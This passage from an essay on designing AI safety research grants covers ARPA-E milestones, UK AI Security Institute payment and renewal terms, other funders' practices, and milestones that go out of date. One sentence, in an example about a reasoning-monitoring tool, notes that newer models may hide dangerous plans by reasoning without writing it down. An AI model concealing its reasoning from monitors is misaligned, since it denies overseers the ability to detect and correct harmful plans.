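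Projects that ARPA-E shortened or cut were less likely to produce early outputs than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This is some evidence that staff cut the weaker ones. But a cut can also disrupt a project, and nobody knows what those teams would have produced with full funding. The National Academies point out that the agency recorded what kind of milestone it changed but not precisely why, and that there was no comparison group.

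ARPA-E's approach also takes a lot of skilled staff. The agency had about 15 programme directors for a budget of about $280 million a year. At that ratio, a funder giving $1 billion a year would need more than 50. Individual directors may be replaceable, though, since about 70% of projects changed director at least once, and these projects were no more likely than others to end early or miss their milestones.

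Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues think this model works best for research with a clear mission and a technology at an early stage of development. Some AI safety research, such as building tools to monitor AI agents, fits that description. Early theoretical work fits less well, because a programme director may know no better than the researcher what progress should look like after three months.

### How AI safety funders stage and renew grants

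The Alignment Project, a fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, has some of the strictest payment terms in the field. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, the fund pays monthly in arrears, and only after grantees submit reports on their milestones. It considers one advance payment in exceptional cases. When a project ends, staff check a final report to see whether it achieved everything agreed. Another fund that the institute opened in March 2025 also pays monthly in arrears.

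*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) recommends that projects last 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months if the institute funds them directly. If a group can't finish, the funders hold a formal review and may stop paying or ask for part of the money back, unless there is a good reason. Extra funding is possible but not guaranteed. Each project also has a research sponsor, an expert who can discuss progress and problems, which provides some of the feedback that Manso's theory recommends.

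How harsh these terms are depends on how staff read the reports. Monthly reporting is compatible with exploration only if an honest account of a failed experiment counts as meeting a milestone. The fund also supports some long-term theory. The UK AI Security Institute describes one project in which economists use the theory of rules and incentives to study how to control advanced AI, and it would be hard to set a useful monthly target for that.

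Payment in arrears also favours large institutions. A group that spends £20,000 a month and waits two months for each payment needs £40,000 of its own. A university can easily cover that, but a new non-profit may not be able to.

Grantees can't count on a renewal even if they meet every milestone. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment fund awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects in its first round. The institute's *Our priority research areas* told applicants to expect another round in summer 2026, but the institute's *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme in 2026 unlikely. The institute does expect to run other academic grant programmes. Still, researchers who took a risk in the hope of long-term support would have reason to be disappointed, however well they did.

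Coefficient Giving relies much more on judgement, informed by its regular calls with grantees and by researchers' reputations. It doesn't seem to have published a rule that ties renewal to milestones. Its grantmakers can therefore tolerate early failure, but mostly from people they already trust. New groups have no reputation to protect them after a bad first year, and in the NIH study new researchers were also penalised most for taking risks.

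Grantees of the now-closed Long-Term Future Fund who wanted more money normally applied again. A manager at a related fund for community building said that checking on past grants helped in deciding whether to renew them. The manager also admitted to rarely writing down in advance what success would look like. Without written criteria, a funder can give credit for unexpected successes, but can also easily find reasons to renew a group it likes.

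None of these funders seems to have published how many renewals it refuses or what happened to the groups it turned down. Without that information, nobody can estimate what the 70% and 30% in the staging example would be for real grants.

### Matching the design to the project

Strict milestones are only one way to protect a funder's money, and they suit some projects much better than others.

| Design | Best suited to | Main drawback |
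|---|---|---|
| Payment on delivery | Work the group already knows how to do | The group bears the cost of failure |
| Checkpoints to learn, with funding guaranteed | Exploratory research | The funder pays for some projects that have stalled |
| Renewal based on judgement of the work | Groups with several projects or unpredictable results | It takes expert time and can favour friends |
| Long exit grants | Small groups with few other funders | Money goes to work the funder no longer wants most |

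Payment on delivery makes sense for running a known test on a new model or turning a working prototype into reliable software. A group with a 95% chance of success would need to charge only about 5% more than its costs to break even on average. But a group with a 34% chance of meeting its milestone, as in the staging example, would have to charge almost three times its costs, and more if it disliked the risk. Few exploratory groups could afford to work on those terms.

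For exploratory work, a funder can guarantee the full term and use checkpoints only to learn how the work is going. It might ask what surprised the group, what it has abandoned and what help it needs. It could still stop the project for misconduct, serious danger or complete inactivity. Grantees will be frank only if they trust the guarantee, so it should be in the contract. As Azoulay told MIT News, researchers have to believe that short-term failure won't count against them.

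Funders could test whether such guarantees lead to bolder work. Azoulay has proposed telling a random selection of NIH grantees that they will get between one and five extra years of funding, and excusing others from annual progress reports. An AI safety funder could do the same with a few dozen grants, but it would probably need to pool its results with other funders' to detect all but very large effects.

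Renewal based on judgement means reading what the group produced, including work it never promised, and asking whether the group deserves more money. *Why ex post peer review encourages high-risk research* (2021) argues that reviewers who judge finished work encourage more risk than those who judge proposals, because they can see how valuable the results are. A funder could encourage risk in the same way by renewing a group for one excellent result despite three failed projects. But a group that has tried only one risky idea may have nothing to show, so this works best for groups large enough to try several.

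Exit grants, like HHMI's two years of extra money, make failure less damaging, but they also use up much of what staging saves. If the funder gives half a unit to every project that misses the milestone, staging saves 0.33 instead of 0.66. If the exit grants also rescue half the hits that would otherwise be lost, for instance by giving groups time to find another funder, the loss halves too, from 0.03V to 0.015V, so staging is still the better choice only when V is below 22. The case for exit grants therefore depends mostly on whether they lead to bolder proposals and keep good people in the field.

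A funder can also combine these designs. For the invented $500,000 grant, it could guarantee both years, talk to the group every six months, and test the tool and read the papers after 18 months. A group that won't be renewed would then have six months' notice, and the funder could pay it $125,000 for another six months after the grant ends. If the funder dropped four of ten such groups, these exit grants would add $500,000 to the initial $5 million. That seems a reasonable price if it persuades even one or two groups to try something much more ambitious.

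### When a milestone goes out of date

A two-year milestone can become pointless well before it is due. Suppose that in late 2024 a funder had asked a grantee to build a tool that detects dangerous plans in a model's written reasoning. The grantee might meet the target on the model named in the agreement, but the tool might still miss most dangerous plans in newer models, which can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

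Other milestones, such as delivering software, become too easy to meet once AI systems can do most of the work. The companies meant to use a tool can also change their priorities, as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams did.

Suppose there is a 10% chance each quarter that events make a milestone irrelevant. A milestone due in two years then has a 43% chance of still mattering when it falls due, compared with 81% for one due in six months. This favours short stages, provided renewal decisions are fast. A group that spends two months of every six preparing for renewal loses a third of its time.

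A better solution for many projects is to guarantee the money for longer but revise the milestones every six months, as ARPA-E's directors can. Groups may then replace hard targets with easy ones and blame AI progress. To guard against this, the funder can keep the original target on record, write down why it changed, and ask someone outside the project whether the reason is convincing. The funder should also let a group say that its whole project is now obsolete without losing the rest of its grant, because otherwise the group has a strong incentive to finish work it knows nobody needs.
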